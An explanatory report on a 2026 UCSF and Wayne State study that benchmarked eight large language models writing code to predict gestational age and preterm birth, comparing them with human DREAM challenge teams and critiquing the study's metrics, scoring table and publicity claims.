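# The UCSF and Wayne State Study of Generative AI and Preterm Birth Prediction (February 2026)

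## What the study tested and how its results are measured

In February 2026, research groups at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Wayne State University in Detroit published a test of how well generative AI can write programs that analyse pregnancy data. They gave four prediction tasks to eight large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text to answer written prompts. Human teams had already worked on the same tasks in three DREAM challenges, open scientific competitions in which teams build prediction models and the organisers score them on withheld data. Four of the eight LLMs produced working code. On three tasks, the best LLM-written program came close to the median human team's result, and on the fourth it beat the top team's.

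*Benchmarking large language models for predictive modeling in biomedical research* (Sarwal, Tarca and colleagues, 2026) reported these results in Cell Reports Medicine on 17 February. The two first-named authors were Reuben Sarwal, a master's student at UCSF, and Victor Tarca, a high school student in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The three senior authors were Marina Sirota, interim director of UCSF's Bakar Computational Health Sciences Institute; Tomiko Oskotsky, an associate professor there; and Adi Tarca, a professor at Wayne State's Center for Molecular Medicine and Genetics. Sirota had co-led one of the three competitions and Adi Tarca had led the other two, according to UCSF's news release on the study, *AI Bots Accurately Analyze Big Data Set to Predict Preterm Birth* (Gadye). The team testing the LLMs therefore had firsthand knowledge of the data and of how human teams had performed on them.

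In July 2025 Sarwal, Tarca and colleagues posted the paper under the same title as a preprint, a version not yet peer reviewed. Its abstract stated that the top LLM "matched or exceeded top-performing teams". By the published figures, that is true for only one of the four tasks. The published abstract makes the weaker claim that the best LLM-written results match or exceed the median team on all four tasks and surpass the top team on one. This still slightly overstates the results, because on two tasks the best LLM result fell just short of the median.

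### Preterm birth and the dating of pregnancy

A birth is preterm if it comes before 37 completed weeks of pregnancy, and the study calls it early preterm if it comes before 32. Sarwal and colleagues put the worldwide share of preterm births at about 11%, a common figure in the field that is probably a little high. Bradley, Blencowe and colleagues (2025), in *Born Too Soon*, estimate that 9.9% of live births in 2020 were preterm, or 13.4 million babies, with a plausible range of 9.1% to 11.2%. The 11% matches an older estimate of 11.1% for 2010 by Blencowe, Cousens and colleagues (2013), in an earlier review also titled *Born Too Soon*. Bradley and colleagues now give 9.8% for that year. In the United States the rate was 10.41% in 2025, nearly 380,000 babies, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Preterm Birth Rate Holds at 10.41% as Racial Gaps Persist* (2026).

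Complications of preterm birth are the leading cause of death in children under five. Bradley and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate of 0.9 million such deaths in 2022. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Global, regional, and national burden of preterm birth 1990 to 2023*, used Global Burden of Disease data to estimate about 0.6 million newborn deaths from preterm birth in 2023. The difference is more likely due to estimation methods than to deaths falling by a third in one year. Survivors can have lasting trouble with breathing, the heart, movement, learning or sight. Babies born before 32 weeks face the greatest danger, so the study treats these births as a separate prediction task, though about 85% of preterm births occur between 32 and 37 weeks.

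Gestational age is how far a pregnancy has advanced, in weeks, and it determines whether a birth counts as preterm. If a doctor underestimates it by ten days, a baby born at 38 weeks goes into the records as preterm. Doctors also need gestational age to judge whether a fetus is growing normally and to time treatment and delivery, as *Fetal gestational age estimation using artificial intelligence on non-targeted ultrasound images* (2025) explains.

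The simplest way to date a pregnancy is to count from the last menstrual period. This method assumes that the woman has a regular cycle and remembers the date correctly. *Postnatal gestational age determination by ultrasonographic measurement of transverse cerebellar diameter* (2026) gives the method's error as 3.7 weeks in either direction. Ultrasound is far more accurate early in pregnancy. The same paper gives its error as 5 to 7 days in the first trimester, 7 to 10 days in the second and 21 to 30 days in the third.

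Sarwal and colleagues call ultrasound dating imprecise, with errors that are often several weeks. That is fair for a first scan late in pregnancy but misleading for an early one. Late first scans are still a problem. Bradley and colleagues consider scans acceptably accurate only up to 22 to 24 weeks, and they note that most women worldwide start antenatal care after the first trimester. Sarwal and colleagues also cite a finding that only 55.1% of women deliver within a week of their due date, but this is weak evidence of inaccurate dating because pregnancies vary in length even when the starting date is exactly right.

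When the study came out, Sarwal and colleagues wrote that doctors had no reliable tool for assessing a woman's risk of preterm birth and no effective way to prevent it, except vaginal progesterone for women with a short cervix.

### The four tasks

1. Estimate gestational age from gene activity in the mother's blood. The data record the amounts of RNA, the molecule that cells copy from active genes.
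2. Estimate gestational age from chemical marks on the DNA of the placenta. These marks, called methylation, help control which genes are active, and their pattern shifts as the placenta ages.
3. Predict preterm birth from the bacteria in the mother's vagina. The data give each kind of bacterium's share of the total in a sample.
4. Predict early preterm birth from the same bacterial data.

Only two of the four tasks involve predicting preterm birth, which is unclear from the news release. In its headline, the AI predicts preterm birth, and Gadye describes the job as predicting it from the data of more than 1,000 pregnant women. That description fits the bacterial data, which came from about 1,200 women in nine earlier studies, but omits the blood and placenta data.

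An LLM-written program beat the top human team on one task, estimating gestational age from placental data. A placenta can normally be sampled only at delivery, so this task is more useful for studying how placentas age than for dating a pregnancy in progress.

### What the LLM does and what the prediction model does

The eight LLMs wrote code for prediction models but did not make any predictions about pregnancies themselves. A researcher typed a prompt that described the data, said where to find them, named the outcome to predict and specified how to score the result. The LLM returned a program, usually about a page long, in R or Python, two common languages for data analysis. The researchers then ran the program on their own computer, where it loaded the data, fitted a prediction model, applied the model to new cases and calculated a score.

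The prediction model is a conventional statistical one. For the placenta, the best LLM-written program used ridge regression, a form of linear regression. Its estimate is a weighted sum of features, where a feature is one measured input, such as the strength of one chemical mark at one place on the DNA:

$$\text{estimated age} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_px_p$$

Here each $x$ is a feature and each $b$ is a number that the program sets by fitting the formula to data. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large values of $b$, which makes the method usable when features far outnumber samples. Statisticians have used ridge regression for decades, and the LLM selected it and generated the code to run it.

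Distinguishing the LLM from the prediction model makes the scores easier to interpret. If the LLM's code stops with an error, there is no score. If the code runs but the predictions are poor, the LLM may have chosen a bad method, or the data, such as measurements of vaginal bacteria, may hold little information about the outcome. LLMs that choose the same method for the same data get the same score. On both bacterial tasks, the three best LLM-written programs produced identical predictions.

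### Training sets and test sets

The placental data had roughly 360,000 features and about 2,000 samples for fitting. With that many features, some will correlate with gestational age in those samples by chance. A prediction model that relies on them can reproduce the known ages almost perfectly and still do badly on new placentas.

To check that a prediction model works on data it wasn't fitted to, analysts divide the data into a training set and a test set. The program fits the prediction model to the training set, which contains both the features and the right answers. It then applies the fitted prediction model to the features in the test set and compares the predictions with the answers there. Every score that Sarwal and colleagues compare with a human team's is a test-set score.

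It is easy to let training and evaluation data overlap by mistake. In the competition on vaginal bacteria, 12 people were in both the training data and the data used to evaluate the prediction models, according to a 2025 correction to *Microbiome preterm birth DREAM challenge*. The samples were different, but two samples from one woman are likely to be similar, so a model can score well by using traits peculiar to her that would not help it make predictions for anyone else. The organisers removed the 12 people from the evaluation data.

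A subtler mistake is to select the most predictive features using all the data and only then split off a test set. The test cases have then already influenced the model, so its score is too high. Sarwal and colleagues describe this as a common source of overstated accuracy. They found no leak of information between training and test sets in the code from the four successful LLMs.

### RMSE: how many weeks off

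For the two gestational-age tasks the score is the root-mean-square error, or RMSE, in weeks. Lower is better. With $n$ test cases, true ages $y_i$ and predicted ages $\hat{y}_i$, it is

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2}$$

Suppose a model dates three pregnancies with errors of 1 week, −1 week and 4 weeks. The squared errors are 1, 1 and 16, and their mean is 6, so the root mean square error (RMSE) is √6, or about 2.45 weeks. The mean absolute error, which averages the errors without their signs, is (1 + 1 + 4) / 3 = 2 weeks. RMSE is higher because squaring gives the largest error more weight. That is useful here because a four-week error is more likely than a one-week error to change a woman's care.

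How good an RMSE is depends on how widely the true ages vary. A program that ignored every feature and predicted the average age for each pregnancy would have an RMSE equal to the standard deviation of the true ages. An RMSE of two weeks is therefore impressive if the samples run from week 10 to week 40, but worse than always guessing the average if nearly all of them lie between weeks 37 and 41. For the same reason, comparing an RMSE from the blood data with one from the placental data does not show which task the programs performed better on. It is fairer to compare a program's RMSE with those of other entrants on the same test set.

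### AUROC: how well the cases are ranked

The bacterial tasks have a yes-or-no outcome, so the measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) rather than error in weeks. The prediction model gives each woman a risk score, and the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen preterm case has a higher score than a randomly chosen term case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

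If two women who delivered preterm have scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three who delivered at term have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one preterm and one term case. The 0.8 is higher than all three term scores, and the 0.4 is higher than two of them. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

The name comes from a graph that plots the share of preterm cases caught against the share of term cases falsely flagged. The program flags every woman whose score is above a chosen cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.45, it flags the women who scored 0.8 and 0.5, so it catches half of the preterm cases and raises a false alarm for a third of the term cases. Lowering the cut-off from high to low traces a curve, and the area under that curve is again 5/6.

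AUROC differs from accuracy in the everyday sense. An April 2026 Live Science article about the study, *AI-written code can beat humans at biomedical analysis, some studies find*, defines accuracy as the number of correct predictions divided by the total. The study did not score its programs by accuracy, which would have been a poor measure for preterm birth. If 10 women in 100 deliver early, a program that predicts a term birth for everyone is right 90% of the time but identifies no one at risk. Its AUROC is 0.5. However, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score in the example would leave it at 0.83, so a good AUROC does not mean that a woman with a score of 0.4 has a 40% chance of delivering early.

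A small gap between two scores on a finite test set can arise by chance. To estimate how much an RMSE could vary by chance, Sarwal and colleagues used the bootstrap, redrawing the test cases at random 1,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the RMSE each time. For AUROC, they used a standard formula called the DeLong method. They then compared the best LLM result on each task with the top human team's and reported a p value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the two were equally good. They counted p values below 0.05 as significant.

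For gestational age, the scores are RMSEs, but the p values come from a test that compares absolute errors. A prediction model can do better than another on one measure and worse on the other. For example, a model that is always off by 2.2 weeks has a lower RMSE than the model in the worked example (2.2 versus 2.45 weeks) but a higher mean absolute error (2.2 versus 2 weeks).

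## The three human competitions behind the comparison

The human results in the study come from three DREAM challenges, held in 2019, 2022 and 2024. *Crowdsourcing assessment of maternal blood multi-omics for predicting gestational age* (Tarca, Pataki and colleagues, 2021) describes the competition on gene activity in blood. *Microbiome preterm birth DREAM challenge* covers the one on vaginal bacteria, and *Placental epigenetic clocks derived from crowdsourcing* (Bhatti, Sufriyana and colleagues, 2025) covers the one on the placenta.

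### How a DREAM challenge works

DREAM stands for Dialogue for Reverse Engineering Assessments and Methods. Gustavo Stolovitzky, a co-author of the LLM study, pioneered the format while at IBM, according to Wayne State University. The subjects of earlier challenges included the progression of the nerve disease ALS and the smell of molecules.

The organisers choose an outcome and a scoring measure, publish the training set and withhold the answers for the test set. Teams anywhere in the world can enter using any method, and the organisers rank them by test-set score. Because teams don't score their own models, they have less opportunity to overstate their accuracy.

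In the 2019 competition, teams received the features of the test cases and submitted predicted ages. In the 2022 competition, they submitted the prediction model itself, packaged with the software it needed, and the organisers ran it on test data the teams never saw.

Another difference is that teams in 2019 and 2022 learned their test scores while the competition was still open. Each team could enter up to five times, a public leaderboard showed the scores, and only the team's best entry counted. Counting only the best entry can improve a team's result slightly through luck alone. Suppose a team enters five equally good models, each with a true RMSE of 5.0 weeks, and they score 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 because of chance variation in the test cases. The team's official result is 4.8. Teams can also use the scores to decide what to try next.

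| | Blood, 2019 | Vaginal bacteria, 2022 | Placenta, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Activity of genes across the genome | Shares of bacterial groups, measures of diversity, basic facts about the woman | Methylation at hundreds of thousands of DNA sites |
| Training set | 367 samples | 3,578 samples from 1,268 women | 1,842 placental samples |
| Test set | 368 samples | 331 samples from 148 women | 384 placentas |
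| Origin of test set | New data from Detroit | Unpublished data from Wayne State and Stanford | New data from the organisers |
| Test scores shown during the competition | Yes, for up to five entries | Yes, for up to five entries | No |

### The 2019 challenge: gene activity in blood

Wayne State University and the Perinatology Research Branch of the US National Institutes of Health launched the first competition with several partners. They had measured gene activity in 703 blood samples from 133 women in Detroit. Forty-nine of the women had a normal pregnancy and gave birth at term. Another 71 gave birth preterm without medical intervention, 37 of them after their waters had broken early. The remaining 13 had early pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure, and their doctors delivered the babies before 34 weeks. The organisers added 32 public samples from 16 normal pregnancies, for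 a total of 735 samples from 149 pregnancies.

More than half of these pregnancies had complications, a far higher share than in the general population. Tarca and colleagues think this made gestational age look harder to predict than it is, because illness and approaching labour also alter gene activity.

The laboratory measured gene activity with microarrays, chips that carry probes for genes across the whole genome. The organisers turned the raw chip images into one activity value per gene and corrected for batch effects, differences that arise when a laboratory processes samples in groups, on different days or with different supplies. The winning team narrowed the genes down to 6,106, which was still more than 16 times the number of training samples.

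The organisers randomly assigned each woman, with all her samples, to either the training set or the test set. Women gave about five samples each on average. The organisers kept the 32 samples that were already public out of the test set, so no team could have trained on test samples beforehand. They also withheld the women's diagnoses and did not reveal which samples came from the same woman, so teams could not follow one woman's gene activity through her pregnancy.

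The leaderboard was open for 85 days, from 22 May to 15 August 2019, and received 331 entries from 87 teams. Only 37 teams made the final ranking, because the organisers required a description of the method and the code. Wayne State University reports more than 500 participants, a figure that counts individual researchers across both parts of the competition.

To check how much the ranking owed to luck, the organisers used the bootstrap, ranking the teams again on each of 1,000 resampled test sets. They treated the difference between a team and the one ranked just below it as real if the higher-ranked team won more than three times as often as it lost. The winning team cleared this threshold against the runner-up.

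The LLM study used only this part of the 2019 competition. In the other part, teams predicted preterm birth from blood samples taken before the women had symptoms. They first submitted predictions, as in the gestational-age part. The organisers then realised that women who later gave birth preterm might differ from the others in when, or how often, they had given blood, and that a model could base its predictions on that difference instead of on the women's biology. For the final phase, the organisers asked teams for their code and ran it on 70 pairs of training and test sets, in which the two groups matched in the number and timing of samples. Thirteen teams took part in that phase.

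### The 2022 challenge: vaginal bacteria

The microbiome challenge ran from 5 July to 16 September 2022. Its training data came from nine earlier studies and covered 1,268 women. Of these, 851 gave birth at term and 417 preterm, including 170 before 32 weeks. Some studies took a single sample from each woman, but most took several during pregnancy.

The nine sets of data were not comparable at first. All the studies had identified bacteria by a gene called 16S rRNA, which every bacterium carries. Some stretches of the gene, known as variable regions, differ from one kind of bacterium to another, so a laboratory can identify a bacterium by reading one or two of them. But the laboratories had read different regions, using different chemistry and machines, so two of them could test the same swab and report sequences for the same bacterium that did not overlap at all.

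When the organisers plotted the unprocessed data, the samples clustered by laboratory technique. If one study had included more preterm births than another, a model could therefore score well on the training data by identifying which study a sample came from, but that method would be useless for predicting a new patient's outcome.

The organisers solved most of this with a program called MaLiAmPi, which places all the sequences on one family tree of bacteria. It works in five steps:

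1. Reduce each study's raw readings to a list of distinct sequences, each a short fragment of the 16S gene.
2. Search a public database for full-length versions of the gene that match each fragment, aiming for ten per fragment.
3. Build a single family tree from the full-length genes.
4. Place every fragment at the point on the tree where it fits best.
5. Group fragments that sit close together into "phylotypes", and calculate each phylotype's share of every sample.

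Fragments from different regions of one bacterium's gene should be placed near each other on the tree because they match the same full-length gene. They can then count as the same phylotype even though they don't overlap.

After this step, samples from different studies overlapped in the plots. More than 99% of the bacterial DNA read in the test samples belonged to a phylotype already present in the training data. By contrast, the lists of species names from different studies had little in common, especially for rarer bacteria. The correction was incomplete, however, because the estimated diversity of bacteria in one study, which had used an older sequencing method, was still about ten times the expected level.

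Teams received the phylotypes at three levels of detail, along with the bacteria's species, genus and family. They also received seven measures of diversity, a label for the type of bacterial community, the week of sampling and, where known, the woman's age and race. One leading team worked with 9,743 features at the finest level and 1,871 at the coarsest. Most values were zero, because two people typically share fewer than half of their bacteria when these are compared by exact sequence.

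#### The test data

The test set combined two unpublished collections. Wayne State supplied 159 samples from 60 women, 20 of whom gave birth preterm, 5 of them before 32 weeks. Stanford supplied 172 samples from 88 women, 40 of whom gave birth preterm, 8 of them before 32 weeks. These data became available only after the teams had the training set, so the organisers had to assign the new sequences to phylotypes they had already defined.

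Preterm births made up 41% of the test set, roughly four times their share of births worldwide. The AUROC compares preterm cases with term cases pair by pair, so this imbalance does not bias it. The small number of early preterm births is a bigger problem. With 13 cases, each contributes one thirteenth of the AUROC, so moving one woman from the top of the ranking to the bottom can lower the score by almost 0.08. Later removing the 12 people who were also in the training data made the small test set even smaller.

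For the early preterm task, the organisers used only test samples taken by week 28. A sample taken in week 34 would have revealed the outcome, because a woman still pregnant then cannot give birth before week 32.

The organisers held seminars, answered questions in a forum and supplied a simple prediction model that teams could use as a template. They chose AUROC as the main measure in advance. They ranked the entries by their average AUROC after resampling the test pregnancies 1,000 times.

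#### Conflicting counts

*Microbiome preterm birth DREAM challenge* gives inconsistent figures for participation. Its abstract gives 148 entries for preterm birth and 121 for early preterm birth, "from 318 teams". Its results section gives 136 and 110 entries, from 318 participants. The 318 must be people, or perhaps registrations, because 318 teams could not have produced only 269 entries. The paper does not explain why the entry counts differ, but the lower ones may leave out entries that failed the organisers' checks for completeness.

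The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the test set. Most of it gives 148 women, 60 of whom gave birth preterm, but the section on statistical methods gives 152 and 63. It is a coincidence that the number of entries is also 148.

Gadye's news release gives a figure of more than 1,000 women, which excludes the 149 pregnancies in the blood data and the 2,226 placental samples. Together the three competitions used data from roughly 3,800 pregnancies, or somewhat fewer if some women appear more than once.

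### The 2024 challenge: placental methylation

Entrants in the third competition built epigenetic clocks for the placenta, which are models that estimate its age from methylation. Researchers want these clocks because a placenta that appears older than the pregnancy might be a sign of disease. However, an inaccurate clock can make a placenta appear older than it is. Bhatti and colleagues concluded from the new models that earlier reports of accelerated placental ageing in preterm pre-eclampsia were probably artefacts of the modelling.

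Two notable placental clocks already existed, according to the competition's page on the DREAM Challenges website. One used a chip that measures about 27,000 DNA sites and had a mean absolute error of 2.6 weeks. The other, from 2019, used more training data and a chip that measures about 450,000 sites, and its error on the same test data was 0.96 weeks. The organisers hoped to do better with more samples and newer chips that cover about 850,000 sites.

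The training data were 1,842 placental profiles that other researchers had made public. Each feature is the share of DNA copies in the sample that carry the chemical mark at one site, given as a number between 0 and 1. The LLM study had roughly 360,000 features, fewer than either of the larger chips measures, probably because a site is usable only if all the samples have a reliable reading for it.

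For the test set, the organisers measured methylation in 384 placentas from normal and complicated pregnancies. These measurements were new, so no team could have found them in a public database. Sarwal and colleagues point out that no team saw a test score before the competition closed either. Teams therefore had to judge their own work by cross-validation, which means setting aside part of the training data, fitting a model to the rest and checking its predictions on the part set aside.

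Teams had to do some of the data preparation themselves. *Gestational Age prediction using CpG clusters in regularized regression* (van Bömmel, Patel and Hoffmann, 2025), a set of slides by one competing team, describes that team's preparation. The team removed about 106,000 sites with unreliable readings, then adjusted for the chips' two types of probe, which give readings on somewhat different scales. It also tried to correct for batch effects, apparently without success.

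The organisers did not give the teams clinical information such as pregnancy complications, but this information was publicly available for the training samples, and the winning team used it. That team has since released its clock as an R package, *Placental Epigenetic Clock to Estimate Aging by DNA Methylation*.

### What the organisers did before the LLMs were involved

The slowest parts of the work were complete before Sarwal and colleagues wrote their prompts. The women in Detroit had given blood at prenatal visits scheduled every four weeks, starting in the first or early second trimester. The organisers downloaded the first bacterial data sets in May 2016 and the last in January 2022. Two of the nine sets were available only through a formal application to a US government database. For several others, the organisers had to ask the original researchers for missing information about the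 women. The test samples also required laboratory work, including extracting DNA from frozen swabs and sequencing it.

Predictions from the blood samples were scored against a gestational age calculated from the last menstrual period, or from the first ultrasound scan if the two differed by more than seven days. About 70% of the women had that scan before 14 weeks and 95% before 20 weeks, early enough for it to be fairly accurate. The remaining error of several days hardly affects the scores on the blood task, where predictions are off by weeks. It would matter more for the placenta task, where the best models have an RMSE close to one week.

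The labels for preterm birth are less informative because many of the public records do not show whether labour began on its own or doctors delivered the baby early for medical reasons. Bacteria might help cause a spontaneous preterm birth, but they are less likely to explain a delivery that doctors chose because of, say, high blood pressure. The training data therefore mix births with different causes under one label. All 20 preterm cases in Wayne State's part of the test set were spontaneous.

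The LLMs received data that was already split into training and test sets and had no missing values. Sarwal and colleagues also simplified the bacterial tasks by leaving out the repeated samples from each woman and some of the features that the human teams had used. The LLM-written programs still had to do some preparation, especially for the blood task, where they had to download the data from a public archive, find the gestational ages in the accompanying records and match them to the right samples.

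## How the AI systems were prompted, and which wrote working code

The blood task involved the most data preparation, and LLM-written programs failed on it more often than on any other task. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, the most successful of the eight LLMs, completed it in R.

### One task from prompt to score

Sarwal and colleagues gave the LLM one written prompt. In it, they described the data, the outcome and the measure of accuracy, stated the number of features and how the samples were split into training and test sets, and asked for a plot of the results. The blood data were in the Gene Expression Omnibus (GEO), a public archive run by the US National Institutes of Health.

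The number of features is a useful hint because an analyst who knows that features outnumber samples can rule out ordinary linear regression, which has no unique solution in that case.

The prompt left the LLM to choose the statistical method, the package (ready-made code that a program can load), and any tuning of the method's settings. The LLM also had to decide how to get the blood data into a usable form, which included converting each gestational age from text to a number.

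The LLM wrote all of this code from a description of the tables. It could not open them to check the column names, and it could not run the code to test it. This is single-shot prompting, in which the LLM answers once and the researchers run whatever code it returns.

In this case the program ran to the end. Its RMSE was 5.4 weeks, matching the two other programs that completed the task, and it received full marks.

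Gadye describes the prompts as short but highly specialised, and carefully phrased so that the LLMs would approach the data as the DREAM teams had. The same news release states that the LLMs built their algorithms "with no human input", but that is true only of what happened after the prompt. Researchers who had run the competitions had already decided what to predict, which samples to test on and how to measure success. A newcomer with the same LLM and an unfamiliar data set would have had to make these decisions alone.

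Each LLM-written program also calculated its own score, so it needed the correct answers for the test set, which the competition organisers had withheld from the human teams. A program could have mistakenly used those answers to fit its prediction model, but none from the four successful LLMs did.

### What people changed in the code

The researchers edited the LLMs' code in only two ways. They added lines that saved the raw predictions for their figures, but only to code that already worked. They also disabled any line that would install a package. Before running the programs, they installed every package that any of the LLMs had called for, so that all the code ran with the same software. This probably helped the LLMs a little, since installing packages often causes trouble for beginners.

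The researchers corrected nothing else, so a program that used the wrong column name failed, even though an analyst might have fixed the mistake in a minute. The count of working programs therefore includes only programs that needed no repair, and it understates how useful the code might have been to someone who could debug it.

All the programs ran on one Linux computer with 56 logical processors and about 250 gigabytes of memory. Each LLM wrote code for every task in both R, a language designed for statistics, and Python, a general-purpose language and the usual choice for machine learning.

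### Default settings and chance

Sarwal and colleagues left each LLM's temperature and seed at their defaults. Both settings affect the role of chance in what an LLM writes. An LLM produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it assigns a score $z_i$ to every possible next token and converts the scores to probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

It then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. $T$ is the temperature. Suppose the LLM is writing a program and must name a method next. Only two tokens are plausible, one that begins "ridge", with a score of 2, and one that begins "forest", with a score of 1. The LLM picks ridge regression 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% of the time at 0.5, and almost always near zero. The seed is the number that starts the random draws, so fixing it can make a run repeatable.

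One different token early in a program can change the rest of the program. An LLM that generates "forest" will then load a different package, prepare the data differently and tune different settings than if it had generated another word. The same prompt can therefore produce a working program one time and a broken one the next, and two working programs can differ in accuracy.

### The eight LLMs

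Four of the LLMs wrote at least one working program: o3-mini-high and GPT-4o from OpenAI, DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking from Google. The "high" in o3-mini-high refers to a setting that makes the LLM generate more reasoning before it answers.

The other four wrote no working code. Live Science lists them as Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Coder, Meta's Llama 3.2, Microsoft's Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, which DeepSeek made by training a smaller Qwen model on answers from DeepSeek-R1. All eight LLMs date from 2024 or early 2025, so they are well behind the models available when the study came out.

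The researchers used some of the LLMs online through the developers' own services. They ran others locally with the program LM Studio, on a Windows computer with 192 gigabytes of memory and 24 processor cores. Their software list and discussion indicate that the four successful LLMs ran online and the four unsuccessful ones ran locally.

Sarwal and colleagues take this as support for larger, cloud-hosted LLMs. Size is the more likely explanation, because where an LLM runs does not in itself affect the quality of its code. DeepSeek has published R1's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so an institution with enough hardware could run it locally and should get code of similar quality. The study's closest test of size is between DeepSeek-R1, which completed five of its eight tasks, and the smaller model trained on its answers, which completed none. The two models also differ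 in design and training, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

Local LLMs matter to medical researchers because of privacy. Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic coding without the cloud*, point out that the rules for research on personal data typically forbid sending the data to outside services. Running an LLM on the researchers' own computer avoids this problem. The method in this study also avoids it in principle, because the LLM needs only a description of the data and the program it writes runs locally. The restriction is a bigger problem for agents, because they read results and error messages as they work and can pass personal data to the LLM.

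### The scoring system

Two of the researchers, one of whom or both of whom had contributed packages to R, reviewed the output of each program and gave it up to five points:

- 1 point for obtaining the data and putting them in the right form
- 2 points for fitting a prediction model, applying it to the test set and calculating the score
- 1 point for drawing the plot
- 1 point for accuracy close to that of the best LLM-written program on the task, meaning within 0.1 week for RMSE or 0.02 for AUROC

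With four tasks and two languages, the maximum was 40. Four LLMs scored zero throughout, and the others scored as follows:

| LLM | Language | Blood | Placenta | Preterm birth | Early preterm birth | Subtotal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | Python | 0 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 | |
| | R | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 33 |
| GPT-4o | Python | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | |
| | R | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 18 | 23 |
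| DeepSeek-R1 | Python | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | |
| | R | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 17 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Python | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 | |
| | R | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 19 |

The o3-mini-high model scored 33 points, with 13 in Python (0 + 4 + 5 + 4) and 20 in R (5 + 5 + 5 + 5). Its Python program for the blood task failed, and those for the placenta and early preterm birth tasks each lost a point because they produced no plot.

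Every program in the study scored 0, 4 or 5. The rubric gave one point to a program that handled the data correctly but failed at the modelling stage, but no program scored that way. The ranking is therefore close to a count of working programs: seven for o3-mini-high, five each for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and four for Gemini. One more working program would have added at least four points to Gemini's total and put it level with or ahead of GPT-4o. The order of the bottom three therefore means little, though o3-mini-high's lead is more substantial.

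Accuracy also counts for only one of the ranking's five points, and that point is based on comparing the LLMs with each other, not with people. On early preterm birth, programs earned full marks although the top human team did far better. Gadye correctly writes in the news release that four of the LLMs produced usable code, but elsewhere makes the much stronger claim that they produced prediction models that performed as well as the DREAM teams' models.

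#### Errors in the score table

The table contains at least one apparent mistake. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote R programs for the blood task that gave identical predictions, but only DeepSeek-R1 received the accuracy point. With that point, GPT-4o would have 24.

The placental scores are also odd. The best placental program had an RMSE of 1.12 weeks, so under the stated rule a program needed 1.22 or less to earn the accuracy point. The top human team had 1.24. o3-mini-high earned the point in both languages, which implies that it beat the top team, yet Sarwal and colleagues say only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did. The reviewers may have applied a looser rule, since a note to the table describes the margin as "within one significant digit". The paper's text also mentions three R programs that fitted a model but drew no plot, while the table shows two in R and three in Python. None of these discrepancies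 changes the ranking of the LLMs.

### How many programs worked

Sarwal and colleagues report that 14 of 16 R programs and 7 of 16 Python programs worked. These figures exclude the four LLMs that never produced working code, which makes the success rate look much higher than it was. Across all eight LLMs, 21 of 64 programs worked (33%), as calculated from the paper's table. The rate was 44% in R (14 of 32) and 22% in Python (7 of 32).

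For someone deciding whether to use o3-mini-high, its own record of seven out of eight is the more useful figure. The 33% better indicates how often an LLM chosen from this group without prior knowledge would have produced working code.

Even 64 is too high a count of separate attempts. The researchers' public code repository holds 48 files, one for each combination of LLM, competition and language, so the two bacterial tasks appear to share a file. The results fit this, since for each LLM and language, the two bacterial tasks either both worked or both failed. Counted by file, 15 of 48 (31%) worked.

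### Why programs failed

The causes that Sarwal and colleagues list fall at different points in the program, and most of them come before any statistics.

Some programs tried to load packages that do not exist. LLMs generate likely text, and a likely package name is not always a real one. *PackMonitor* (2026) cites an evaluation in which 16 LLMs answered around 40,000 programming questions, and 19.7% of the packages they recommended did not exist. Small LLMs can do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters generated 100,896 package names, and 48,330 of them (48%) did not exist. This may help explain why the local LLMs in the preterm birth study did so badly, though that study's text does not break down the failures by LLM.

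Invented packages are also a security risk. An attacker can find out which false names LLMs often produce and publish harmful software under those names. The researchers were protected because they had disabled the installation lines, but a beginner who runs LLM-written code unchanged could install the harmful software.

Other programs could not download the blood data from GEO, or downloaded them but could not extract the gestational ages. Some referred to variables that were not in the data. An LLM that cannot open the table can easily make this mistake. For example, if the column is called "GA" and the program uses "gestational_age", it stops with an error.

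Another cause was failing to merge the measurements with the sample information. Gene activity data usually come as a table with one row per gene and one column per sample, while the gestational ages are in a separate table with one row per sample. A program must swap the rows and columns of one table and match the two by sample name before it can fit a model.

Finally, some programs had errors in their calls to the functions that fit a model or draw a plot. For example, a function might accept only a table of numbers and stop if one column contains text.

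When an LLM gets only one attempt, the risk of failure grows with each step. If a program has five steps and the LLM gets each one right 90% of the time, the whole program will run only 59% of the time ($0.9^5$). A human programmer makes the same kinds of mistake but can read the error message and try again.

A second attempt would probably have fixed many of the LLMs' errors. *Can Large Language Models Replace Data Scientists in Biomedical Research?* (2024) sorted the errors in LLM-written R and Python code into six types, including mishandled data and misused packages. The LLMs resolved many errors of these two types when they could read the log of the failed run and revise their code. However, a larger share of the remaining errors then came from programs that ran but failed tests for correct results.

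### Why R did better than Python

Three of the four successful LLMs completed the blood task in R, but no LLM completed it in Python. In their preprint, Sarwal and colleagues attributed R's overall lead to Bioconductor, a large collection of R packages for biological data that includes tools for querying GEO. In the published paper, they added that these packages come with vignettes, tutorials with worked examples of code. An LLM trained on many such examples can reproduce the steps for downloading and reading a GEO record. The LLMs presumably had fewer examples for Python.

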